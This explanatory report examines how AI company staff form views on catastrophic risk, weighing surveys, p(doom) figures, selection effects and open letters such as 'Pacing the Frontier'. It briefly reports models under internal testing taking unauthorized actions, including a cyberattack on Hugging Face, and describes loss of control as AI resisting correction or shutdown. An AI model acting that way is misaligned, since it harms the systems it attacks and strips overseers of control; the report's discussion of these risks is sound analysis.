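# How AI company employees form views on risk, and what changes them

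## Who works at frontier AI companies, and how can their views be known?

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general AI models. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Their employees use new models before anyone outside does, and some say publicly that the technology could end in catastrophe. Employees also own shares whose value depends on selling that technology. Outsiders therefore have good reasons both to listen to them about how dangerous AI is and to discount what they say. Deciding how much to discount is hard, partly because most employees have never said publicly what they think.

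### The companies and their staff

Anthropic's headcount is the most reliable, because the company reported it when it applied to sell shares to the public. It had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). OpenAI had also filed for a listing by August 2026, but confidentially, according to *传OpenAI年化营收突破400亿美元* (2026) from the Chinese finance site 金融界. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI groups are part of much larger companies, whose headcounts include everyone from advertising sales staff to data-centre technicians. A good total for the four is therefore hard to give, though it must be well above 5,300.

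Many employees of frontier AI companies are not researchers. Technical teams make up 56% of Anthropic's workforce, down from 61%, according to a company study reported in *Anthropic наймає досвічених співробітників та уникає молоді* (Сизов, 2026). The rest sell the models, negotiate contracts, pay invoices, recruit or deal with governments. Among technical employees, safety staff work mainly on reducing the risks from models, for instance by testing them for dangerous abilities, while capabilities staff work mainly on making models more capable. Many engineers, such as those who keep the computers running, fit neither label well. A claim about what "people at Anthropic" believe might therefore rest on the views of someone who studies deceptive models or someone who processes contracts.

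All four companies pay staff partly in equity, meaning shares in the company. The shares usually vest, which means the employee comes to own them gradually, commonly over four years. For example, someone granted 4,800 shares that vest monthly over four years gains 100 a month. If she resigns after eighteen months, she keeps 1,800 and gives up 3,000. Many employers add a "cliff", so that anyone who leaves within the first year gets no shares.

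Employees of a private company cannot sell their vested shares on an exchange, so the company may arrange a sale called a tender offer. It sets a price and a time window in which employees may sell some of their shares to outside investors or to the company itself. In the offer that 金融界 described in August 2026, OpenAI was buying $7 billion of shares from current and former staff. In earlier rounds, investors such as Thrive Capital and SoftBank had bought the shares. A stock market listing gives employees a more ordinary way to sell. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out the company's plans for a listing. It also provides for a special class of employee shares with votes on a few limited matters and no economic rights, so the term "employee shares" can refer to something other than pay.

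The pay is high. *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026) reports from company accounts that OpenAI's British arm employed an average of 110 people that year, at a cost of about £2.3 million each. BriefTea's *OpenAI's 110 London staff got about £2.3m each last year*, citing the Guardian, splits the total into £87 million of salaries and £168 million of shares, so about two thirds was equity. *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) puts Anthropic's monthly cost at $107,000 per worker. These averages measure what staff cost their employer, and a few very large awards can pull them far above what a typical engineer or recruiter takes home.

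### What staff worry about, and what p(doom) leaves out

When people at these companies talk about catastrophe, they mostly talk about misuse, loss of control and automated AI research. Misuse, the most familiar of the three, means that somebody uses a model to do something like design a biological weapon or cripple a power grid. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and resists correction or shutdown. Staff have had small-scale warnings of this. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that models under internal testing at Anthropic and OpenAI took unauthorized actions, including a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face.

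Automated AI research could improve AI systems faster than people can follow, which would leave less time to notice either of the other dangers. Anthropic's employees already work in conditions that make this easy to imagine. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026, the AI agents they directed were logging six hours of work for every hour by a human employee. That ratio covers all kinds of work, including sales and administration, so it doesn't measure how much AI research the agents do.

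Much of the argument about AI risk uses p(doom), the probability a person gives to AI causing human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. These figures are less exact than they sound because people attach them to different events. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* lists several. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting models to pursue what their developers intend), gives more than 10% to human extinction within the next decade. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work that underlies modern AI, has given 10% to 20% to extinction, with no deadline in the quoted figure. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given 25% to things going "really, really badly", which could include outcomes that most people survive. Two people may agree about the risk even if one says 10% within ten years and the other says 20% for all time.

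Question wording can also change people's estimates. The research group AI Impacts polled machine learning researchers in 2022, and the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of AI causing extinction or something similarly severe. When the question specified humans losing control of AI, the typical answer was 10%, as Nolan noted. The second figure should not be higher than the first, because losing control is only one way AI could cause such a disaster, so at least some of the answers were rough impressions.

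A person's p(doom) also doesn't show how firmly they hold it. According to Axios, 10% can be shorthand inside a lab for enormous uncertainty about a technology with no precedent. The number is also an estimate about the world, so it doesn't directly imply anything about a particular company or job. An employee can say 25% and still believe that her employer lowers the risk, because less careful rivals would lead if it stopped. Without knowing whether she accepts this "race argument", one can't infer from her p(doom) what she thinks she should do.

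### Four sources of a stated view

If an employee does give a number for the risk, or says that the company's safeguards are good enough, four quite different things could explain the statement.

One is who works there when the question is asked. Companies choose whom to hire, people choose where to apply, and some employees leave. The resulting differences between groups are called selection effects, and they can arise without anyone changing their mind. At Anthropic, this effect could outweigh everything else. Even if all 940 employees from the end of 2024 had stayed, they would have made up less than a fifth of the staff by September 2026. The investor Paul Kedrosky puts the median employee's time at the company at about nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). In a hypothetical case where all 940 stayed and still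 averaged a p(doom) of 20%, while everyone who joined later averaged 10%, the company's average would fall from 20% to about 12%.

Employees' views also depend on what they have learned. They see unreleased models, failed tests and near misses, which is the main reason to care about their opinions. But they learn from each other and read the same internal memos, so the opinions of a thousand employees count for less than those of a thousand independent observers.

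An employee may also have an interest in one conclusion. Motivated reasoning is weighing evidence to reach the conclusion one wants, and someone with years of unvested shares would like the product to be safe. Interests can also push towards alarm, because a safety researcher's budget and standing depend on the danger being real. Axios noted that some outsiders took Hubinger's warning for "fear marketing" ahead of Anthropic's share sale, reasoning that a product powerful enough to end the world must be worth a lot.

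Employees may also say something in public other than what they believe because they fear what others would do or think. This is called preference falsification. Someone worried about risk may keep quiet on a sales team, as may the one person on a team of alarmed safety researchers who thinks the risk is overblown.

Samuel Marks, who leads a research team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", as Nolan reported. If a survey bore him out, with senior staff answering 20% and recent recruits 5%, all four explanations would fit the result equally well. The senior people may have joined years ago, when the company was small and attracted mainly worried people. They may see test results that recruits don't. The recruits, with nearly all their shares still to vest, may find it easier to believe that things will turn out fine.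 Or they may be just as worried but unwilling to tell their new employer.

### The kinds of evidence

Surveys are the obvious way to learn what employees think, and at least one recent survey of frontier staff is large. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared the expectations of 1,334 Anthropic employees with those of US adults. It covered what AI will be able to do and what that will mean for jobs, but not catastrophe. The staff half was an unweighted internal poll that ran across all departments for four days in August 2026, according to a Korean summary of the method, PyTorchKR's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). The respondents equal about a quarter of Anthropic's September headcount. The other three quarters might well think differently, and a large sample doesn't correct for that. Employees could skip a question but had no "don't know" option, whereas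 between 12% and 21% of the public chose "don't know" on the questions that offered it.

Even a representative sample of employees may not answer candidly. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, a questionnaire about how staff use AI, begins by asking for the respondent's name, team and start date. This is harmless when the survey measures how much of someone's work involves a tool, but answers about whether the company was endangering the world would be much less reliable if respondents had to identify themselves.

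Employees can express their views independently of their employer by signing open letters. Nolan reported that more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed one in July 2026 that called for tools to slow automated AI development. A letter shows how many people were willing to sign a text that somebody else drafted, often in terms broad enough to attract many signatures. It reveals almost nothing about the views of those who did not sign, who may disagree, may agree but fear for their jobs, or may have been away when the letter circulated.

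Resignations, such as Jacob Coxon's from Anthropic in September 2026, are hard to dismiss as insincere because the people resigning explain their views in detail and give something up by leaving. But they overrepresent the most alarmed employees, and probably those who can best afford to leave. People who leave without a complaint seldom say so publicly, and some who have one may be under a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbids an employee or former employee to criticise the company. Public posts by people who stay, like those of Hubinger and Marks, avoid part of this problem, but they come from employees secure enough to write them.

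Leaks to reporters can reveal internal messages that their writers never meant to be public, and these may be franker than survey answers. But leaks are biased towards conflict, because people rarely contact a journalist to say that a safety review went well. Readers also usually can't tell whether an anonymous source speaks for a whole department or for a few unhappy people in it.

Companies also survey their own staff for risk reports, their published assessments of their models' dangers and safeguards. The respondents may know the model better than anyone else, but the employer chooses the question, who answers it and which results to publish. Anthropic's study of its workforce, though not about catastrophic risk, shows the same trade-off. According to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, Wilmers and colleagues could draw on employment records, usage data, staff surveys and 17 long interviews,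 which no outsider could have assembled. But Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that outside researchers questioned the motives behind the study and its framing, with a share sale approaching. Their suspicion doesn't show that the findings are wrong, but it does show that an employer's word settles little when the employer has something to sell.

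There seems to be no public survey that asks a representative sample of staff across the frontier companies about catastrophic risk. To run one, a researcher would need a full list of employees, which only the companies hold, and would have to convince respondents that their managers will never see who answered what. Even then, a single round would not separate the four sources. To do that, the researcher would have to survey the same people again a year later, so that new recruits could not shift the result, and compare anonymous answers with named ones. It would also help to know which respondents had shares about to vest.

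## What do surveys say that AI company staff believe?

There is no representative survey of frontier AI company staff, so the evidence comes from surveys of related groups. The number of frontier employees in these surveys is usually either unknown or a few dozen at most. AI researchers in general typically give about a 5% chance of extinction or a comparable outcome. The company employees in these surveys don't seem to differ much from other experts, but there are too few of them to rule out a fairly large difference.

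### AI researchers in general

The usual baseline comes from AI Impacts, whose 2022 poll found a typical answer of 5%. In October 2023 the group ran a larger survey, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025). The researchers contacted people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, and got 2,778 responses from 18,459 working addresses, or 15%. They offered $50 for taking part and described the subject only vaguely, so that people with strong feelings about AI risk wouldn't be the first to reply.

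Respondents imagined machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then assigned probabilities totaling 100% to five long-run outcomes for humanity. The median for the worst outcome, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", was 5%, and 38% of respondents gave it at least 10%. A minority gave much higher numbers, which raised the mean to 9%.

Each respondent also got one of three more direct questions about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median was 5% or 10%, depending on the version, and between 41% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%. The version about humans losing control of AI had the highest share, the same inconsistency as in 2022, so "5%" is probably best read as "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out".

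About 68% of these researchers thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of those optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. About 70% wanted society to prioritize safety research more than it did, but only 35% said that slower progress would make them most hopeful about the future. So someone can have a p(doom) of 5% or 10% and still want to keep building AI, and it would not be surprising to find such people working at AI companies.

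Grace and colleagues also found that seniority made little difference to the probability respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome. Samuel Marks's remark that senior Anthropic employees are more concerned therefore doesn't seem to apply to the whole field, though senior professors and senior Anthropic employees have seen rather different things. Respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities, but it's hard to tell whether thinking about the risk made them more worried or being worried led them to think about it more.

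The headline figures pool answers from people who had published at one of the six venues, whether they worked at universities, frontier companies or other businesses that use AI. Frontier company staff who had not published there, such as salespeople and engineers whose work the company keeps secret, could not take part. The survey is also dated, since most of Anthropic's current staff joined after it closed.

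### Why an open question gives a different picture

In June and July 2024, a team at University College London emailed 99,516 people who had recently posted papers on AI (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*). They report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. They analysed 4,260 responses, or 4.3% of the people emailed.

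O'Donovan and colleagues asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" rather than asking for a probability, and sorted the 3,718 written answers by hand. Only 3.4% named existential risk. The most common answer was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). They present the result as a corrective to the attention extinction gets in the media and in policy.

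The open-question result is evidence against the idea that most AI researchers think about extinction all day, but it is compatible with a median p(doom) of 5%. If every researcher put the probability of extinction at 5% but worried more about misinformation, which they can already see happening, the median answer to a probability question would be 5%, and none would name extinction in answer to the open question.

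Grace and colleagues asked some respondents to their 2023 survey how much concern eleven scenarios deserved. The spread of false information, such as deepfakes, ranked highest, with 86% saying it deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with the wrong goals ranked well below it, even though the survey's median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5%.

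Both kinds of question distort the answer a little. People who get a probability question have to put a number on extinction, which they may not have thought about for months. Someone with no firm view is likely to pick a small, round number such as 5%. The examples that come with the question also affect the answer. In an earlier forecasting study that Grace and colleagues cite, two ways of asking college graduates about existential risk from AI gave answers nearly six orders of magnitude apart. The estimates were much lower when people saw the odds of other rare events. AI researchers are used to numbers and may be harder to influence, but the wording probably affects their answers too.

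O'Donovan and colleagues object, more basically, that probability questions treat researchers as if they had privileged access to the future and hide how unsure and divided they are. That seems right when only the median is reported. It's a less convincing reason not to ask the questions, since the spread of answers in the 2023 survey is how we know that researchers disagree so much.

The open question has the opposite fault, because a worry that everyone ranks second scores zero. The result also depends on how the researchers categorise answers. The London team counted "alignment and control" (4.0%) separately from existential risk (3.4%), and had further categories for advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Together these come to 12% at most, since some answers fell into several categories. On that broader count, worries about advanced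 AI itself would be slightly more common than malicious use, but still less common than malicious use and misuse combined.

Of the respondents, 77% worked in universities or research organisations, and the rest worked in industry or government. Karanam writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure was consistent between academia and industry. But researchers in firms were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. They also named hype as their main worry more often (7% against 4%), and jobs slightly more often (9% against 7%). "Firms" here means any company with an employee who posts AI papers, so these differences might not hold at OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

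### Fourteen people from industry

One survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), compares the views of industry staff, academics and safety researchers on catastrophic risk. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors from one large machine learning conference, and 111 answered. They rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). For the statement "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", industry respondents averaged 3.57, academics 3.27 and safety researchers 1.57. These averages could easily be mistaken for evidence that industry is complacent.

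The industry average appears to come from about fourteen people, because all nine industry averages that Field published match whole numbers divided by fourteen, after rounding. All nine averages for safety researchers likewise match whole numbers divided by seven. If five of the fourteen had chosen the next answer down, the industry average would have been 3.21, below the academics' average. The gap between the two groups is 0.30 points, which is smaller than its standard error of about 0.36, roughly the difference that chance in who answers tends to produce. So the survey provides almost no evidence that industry staff are more dismissive of catastrophe than academics.

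The same fourteen people were also the group that agreed least that safety work "often slows important progress and wastes time", averaging 1.86, against 2.29 for academics and 2.14 for safety researchers. These gaps are no more reliable than the earlier one, but anyone who quotes the first comparison should probably quote this one too.

The two-point gap between industry staff and safety researchers is too large to be luck, even with so few people. But most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge for people who want to work on AI safety, where Field was also based. People who think the risks are overstated have little reason to apply. This selection effect makes the gap weak evidence of how safety staff and capabilities staff differ within a frontier company.

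### The surveys nearest to frontier staff

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, came closer to surveying AI company staff. They listed organisations behind frontier models, ranked by the computing power used in training, and added well-funded AI start-ups and developers of models that did well on public leaderboards. They then picked research and engineering staff at random within each organisation. This method is much better than starting from a list of published authors because it can reach people who never publish, but it still leaves out salespeople and recruiters.

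Between October 2025 and February 2026 the team contacted 4,866 experts, including economists and policy researchers, but only 147, about 3%, completed the survey. After the team checked that respondents belonged to the groups they were meant to represent, 27 AI industry professionals remained. Anthropic alone has about two hundred times as many employees. Because the team tried to cover as many organisations as possible, probably only a few respondents came from any one company.

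The survey took eight hours on average to complete and paid experts $100 an hour. Anthropic spends more than $600 per worker for each working hour, so the fee probably attracted few of its staff. Those who took part presumably enjoy forecasting or had time to spare.

Karger and colleagues asked about economic growth, employment, inequality and policy, not about catastrophe. Their results are still relevant because what people expect AI to be able to do affects how dangerous they think it will be. Most of their analyses combine industry staff with 25 policy researchers as "AI experts", so company employees make up only about half of that group. They compared the experts with the general public and with "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

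These AI experts and the other groups all forecast annual US growth of 2.4% or 2.5% around 2030. For 2050, the AI experts' median forecast was 3.0% and the economists' was 2.5%. The groups differed more under the survey's "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses humans at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. In that case, the AI experts expected growth of 5.3% by 2050, superforecasters 4.0% and economists 3.5%. But all the groups, including the AI experts, considered the rapid scenario the least likely of the survey's three.

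The AI experts disagreed among themselves far more than they disagreed with the economists. In the "slow" scenario, AI in 2030 is little more than a capable assistant. A quarter of the AI experts gave this a chance of 16.5% or less, while another quarter gave it 60% or more. Karger and colleagues found that differences between groups were generally small compared with differences within them. If that holds for staff at frontier AI companies, you can infer less than you might think about someone's expectations from the fact that they work at OpenAI. However, the team warns that the results for its smaller groups describe the people it recruited, not the wider populations they came from.

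The Forecasting Research Institute, where several of the same researchers work, also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members make forecasts every month. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* reports that in its first months the panel had 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 people in AI policy. Twenty of the industry members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Nvidia mainly sells chips, so probably fewer than twenty worked at frontier AI companies.

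The institute made 408 comparisons between the four groups' answers to questions about the speed of AI progress. It found statistically significant differences in 32 of them, or 7.8%. At the 5% threshold it used, about 20 would be expected by chance alone. The institute concluded that there were no discernible differences between the groups, and noted that this casts doubt on the popular idea that AI company employees are more bullish about progress than other experts.

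It does cast some doubt, but less than it seems to. About three quarters of the industry group worked outside those five companies, so a distinctive frontier view would be heavily diluted. If the 20 people at those companies gave an event a probability 20 percentage points higher than the other 56 did, the industry group's average would rise by only about 5 points, which a comparison between groups of this size could easily miss. More importantly for this subject, the 408 comparisons were about how fast AI would improve, and people who agree about that can disagree completely about whether it will be safe.

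The early waves also show the need for careful wording. The institute first reported that its experts gave a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. It had actually asked them to predict what share of the panel would, in 2030, pick "rapid" as the closest match to reality. An expert could answer 23% whether certain of that share or only making a best guess, so the answer doesn't show how likely they thought rapid progress was. The institute corrected its text after readers pointed this out.

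The panel turned to danger in its ninth wave, between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results. The main question was about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. The experts answered separately for a world where AI progress up to 2030 is slow and a world where it is rapid:

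| Catastrophe happens by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These are medians for all the experts, so at most a small fraction of the answers came from frontier staff. They also can't be compared with the 5% from the 2023 survey, because the surveys cover different outcomes. A disaster that killed a fifth of humanity would count here, even if the survivors recovered. This survey would not count a future in which AI permanently took control without killing many people, though the 2023 survey would.

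The median expert gave a 62% chance of a smaller disaster, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public gave 35%. On this question, the experts were more worried than the public, but the superforecasters, who are not chosen for their knowledge of AI, were more worried than either group.

Splitting the forecast by speed of progress is useful for thinking about company staff, because people who agree about how dangerous each speed would be can still disagree about the overall risk. Suppose two people both accept the experts' medians of a 10% risk by 2100 if progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow. (For simplicity, this example ignores anything in between.) An academic who puts the chance of rapid progress at 25% gets an overall risk of 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%. A frontier company employee who has been using an unreleased model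 for a month and puts that chance at 90% gets 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 2% = 9.2%, more than twice the academic's figure.

If a survey finds that frontier staff have a higher p(doom) than other researchers, one of the first explanations to check would be that staff think rapid progress is more likely. Staff who trusted their company's safeguards might also think rapid progress much more likely than academics do but less dangerous, and end up with the same overall p(doom). Telling these cases apart would require asking the same employees about both speed and danger. Anthropic's August 2026 staff poll could provide answers only about speed.

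### Who doesn't answer

Between 85% and 97% of the people these researchers contacted did not take part. Their views may differ from those of the people who answered, which would bias the results.

If employees who worry about catastrophe are more likely to answer a survey because the subject matters to them, the survey will overstate how common that worry is. For example, a researcher might email all 1,000 employees of a company where 400 are worried. If 15% of the worried employees and 10% of the others answer, there are 60 answers from each group, and the survey shows that 50% of staff are worried when the truth is 40%. If 20% of the worried employees answer, there are 80 answers from them and 60 from the others, and the survey shows 57%. With the same response rates, surveying a company ten times as large would give the same wrong percentages with a smaller margin of error.

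Surveys can also understate worry, because worried employees might avoid them for fear that their manager will see the answers. If worried employees were half as likely to answer as their colleagues, only 25% of respondents at the same company would be worried. It isn't obvious which effect would be larger at frontier companies.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among the roughly 20,000 researchers whom AI Impacts invited to take a survey in 2023. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he read the questions and declined because he thought many of them took the viewpoint of people who already believe in existential risk. Others may have declined for the same reason. Grace and colleagues report that 492 people, about 15% of those who opened the survey, answered nothing. Some of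 them were surely just busy, but if many shared Dietterich's opinion, the published probabilities are too high.

Grace and colleagues checked for this problem. Most of the groups they could compare had responded at similar rates, and only about 10% of respondents said they had thought extensively about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. This is decent evidence that the survey wasn't dominated by people already very worried about AI. It can't rule out a smaller bias, because two people of the same age, seniority and country may still differ in how willing they are to answer a questionnaire on extinction. Karger and colleagues could adjust their economists' results for experience and location, which changed most of them only modestly, but they had too few industry staff to do the same for that group.

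This problem is worse in journalism. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, about as many people as the industry group in the economic survey. Worried people are the most likely to talk, so such reporting can show that the fear exists inside the companies, and perhaps what it is about, but not how common it is.

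Supposing that everyone who didn't answer a survey holds the same view gives the widest possible range for the true result. If 15% of staff answer and half of them say they are worried, the share of all staff who are worried could be anywhere from 7.5% to 92.5%. The extremes are implausible, but ruling them out requires an assumption about the people who didn't answer. If 80% of staff answer with the same split, the range narrows to between 40% and 60% without any such assumption. About a quarter of Anthropic's workforce answered its internal poll, so the same split there would give a range of 12.5% to 87.5%.

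## What do staff open letters show?

The surveys about catastrophe included a few dozen frontier employees at most, while over a thousand people at frontier companies signed an open letter in July 2026, most of them by name. But signing a letter can be risky or pointless, so the number of signatures depends on more than what people believe. Some employees who care a great deal about a request won't sign if it's risky, and others who barely care will sign a mild request that the chief executive supports.

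### From Project Maven to the Pentagon dispute

Google employees wrote the best-known early letter in 2018. They asked the company to withdraw from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to analyse drone footage, and to promise never to build technology for war. About 4,000 people eventually signed, roughly 5% of the staff of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Several employees also resigned (Fortune, 2026). TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* reports that Google let the contract expire and published a set of ethical principles for AI. The success was partly temporary, because Google has since removed the language on weapons from those principles, according to The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*.

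In November 2023, OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees, about 90%, signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. He returned within days. No staff letter about AI risk has had close to that level of support, but the number of signatures is a poor measure of what employees privately thought of Altman. The crisis threatened a share sale that would have made many of them rich, and once most of the company had signed, anyone who hadn't would have stood out. Even Ilya Sutskever, a board member who had voted to remove Altman, signed.

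"A Right to Warn", in June 2024, was much smaller. Thirteen current and former employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, asked AI companies to support "a culture of open criticism" and not to retaliate against staff who go public about risks after other channels have failed. About half of them withheld their names, as Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) noted, including all four current OpenAI employees, the only signatories OpenAI could still fire. It is hard to tell what the letter changed, because OpenAI's agreements with departing staff were already causing a scandal. Three of the seven named signatories, Neel Nanda, William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, signed "Pacing the Frontier" two years later.

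In September 2024, more than 100 current and former employees of frontier AI companies urged California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to sign SB 1047. The bill, which Newsom vetoed, would have required developers of the most powerful models to take precautions against catastrophic harm, and would have protected whistleblowers. OpenAI had opposed the bill, so the OpenAI employees who signed were publicly contradicting their employer. A hundred signatures from people who contradict their employers may be better evidence of conviction than several hundred on a letter that management likes.

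The next large letter was about military use. In early 2026, the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to drop its limits on using its models for domestic mass surveillance and for weapons that kill without human oversight. In "We Will Not Be Divided", employees of Google and OpenAI urged their own companies to refuse the same demands. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* reported more than 450 signatures from verified employees, about half of them anonymous. By 28 February, the letter had 573 signatures from Google and 93 from OpenAI, according to *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026). The total later approached 1,000.

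The Ukrainian outlet Hvylya, citing The Atlantic, reported that Altman told OpenAI's staff he would draw the same red lines as Anthropic, but soon signed his own Pentagon deal. At Google, more than 600 employees signed another letter in April, asking the company to refuse classified military work. The signers included more than 20 directors and vice presidents, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). Google made the deal anyway. Its terms rule out autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance without human oversight but give Google no right to veto lawful government decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*.

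*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) contrasts this defeat with Maven and suggests that staff have lost much of their leverage. If so, employees who expect to be ignored may stop signing letters, even if they are as worried as the 4,000 signers were in 2018.

### What "Pacing the Frontier" asked for

The largest letter about the pace of AI development came out on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its models' attack on Hugging Face. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked the US government to back an international project to build the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It raised concerns about AI systems that do AI research, and warned of "a real risk" that progress would outrun people's ability to understand or control the results.

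The letter does not call for a slowdown now, mention extinction, explain how to decide when to slow down, or commit the signatories' employers to anything. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, said that "they don't want a pause" but do want the option later (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

The signatories attributed the delay to a race, writing that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by pressing on, whatever the others do, but all would be better off if everyone held back. An employee who accepts that stopping alone would do no good can therefore sign the letter and continue training models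 without contradiction.

In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi, who supports the letter, thinks its vagueness was deliberate and wise. People could sign without agreeing on whether a slowdown is needed yet or how bad the worst outcome might be, and "pace" put off fewer of them than "pause" would have. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligent AI, thought the vagueness made things too easy for the signatories, because outsiders could read "emerging risks" as today's security breaches while signatories privately meant the end of humanity. The vagueness probably won signatures, but it also makes each one less informative, since an employee with a p(doom) of 1% could have signed alongside one with a p(doom) of 50%. One OpenAI signatory wrote that she was "not in favor of stopping", while another thought the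 world might soon need an indefinite ban on AI development.

Senior signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter as companies. Recruiters and account executives signed too, so the letter reached beyond research teams.

It's too early to say what the letter has achieved. Altman had talked with the White House about building tools to pace AI (Axios, *AI's manifesto war*, 2026). In September, Amodei went further than the letter and urged companies to slow down, and other major developers backed him (White, *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*). In December, he proposed a legal "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, and Anthropic was already running a 14-day version internally (Parekh, *AI: Pacing 2.0*, 2026). Amodei might have done all this without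 the letter, since Anthropic had called for a coordinated pause mechanism in June. One reader of thezvi's post doubted that the letter would move Washington, arguing that staff letters work when they put pressure on an employer, as the one for Altman's return did. Another reader, who sometimes talks to policymakers, replied that such public signals are very useful to policymakers because they give them cover to act.

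### What share of staff signed?

On the first day there were 1,134 signatories, of whom 267 were anonymous, according to a copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved that evening. They break down by employer as follows:

| Employer | Signatories | Anonymous | Anonymous share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 128 | 24% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 58 | 18% |
| Google | 191 | 67 | 35% |
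| Meta | 62 | 11 | 18% |
| Others | 18 | 3 | 17% |

Andrew Trask, whose figures thezvi reproduced, compared slightly later counts with the number of people who listed each company as their employer on LinkedIn. He got 9.8% for Anthropic (546 of 5,567), 3.3% for OpenAI (350 of 10,473) and 1.9% for Google DeepMind (199 of 10,219).

Anthropic's true share was probably a little higher, because the LinkedIn headcount for July looks too high. The company reported only about 5,300 employees at the end of September, after two more months of hiring. OpenAI's share rose slightly, since 394 of its employees had signed by October, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just fired.

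Trask seems to have calculated the 1.9% figure for Google by dividing signatories from all of Google, including at least one from its cloud business, by the headcount of DeepMind alone. If that headcount is right, the share of DeepMind staff who signed must be below 1.9%. Google had about 187,000 employees in mid-2025, according to Lee (2026), and only about 0.1% of them signed. Meta's 62 signatories are also a tiny share of its tens of thousands of employees, though its AI staff would be a fairer comparison.

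The share of staff who sign an open letter can be higher or lower than the share who are worried, so we can't conclude from the letter that at least 10% of Anthropic's staff are worried about losing control of AI research. Imagine a company of 1,000 people where 300 are worried. If a quarter of those 300 sign, along with 5% of the others, the letter gets 75 + 35 = 110 signatures. At a second company of the same size, only 80 people are worried. Half of them sign, and so do 70 colleagues who think the request is reasonable or who noticed that their boss had signed. That letter also gets 110 signatures, even though the first company has nearly four times as many worried employees.

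The number of signatures also depends on how hard the organisers try. More than 4,500 Google workers signed a petition about layoffs, according to TechSpot, over twenty times as many as signed "Pacing the Frontier" on its first day. They may worry more about their jobs, but nearly anyone at Google can have an opinion on layoffs, while someone who works on advertising or maps might reasonably have thought that a letter from frontier AI staff wasn't meant for them.

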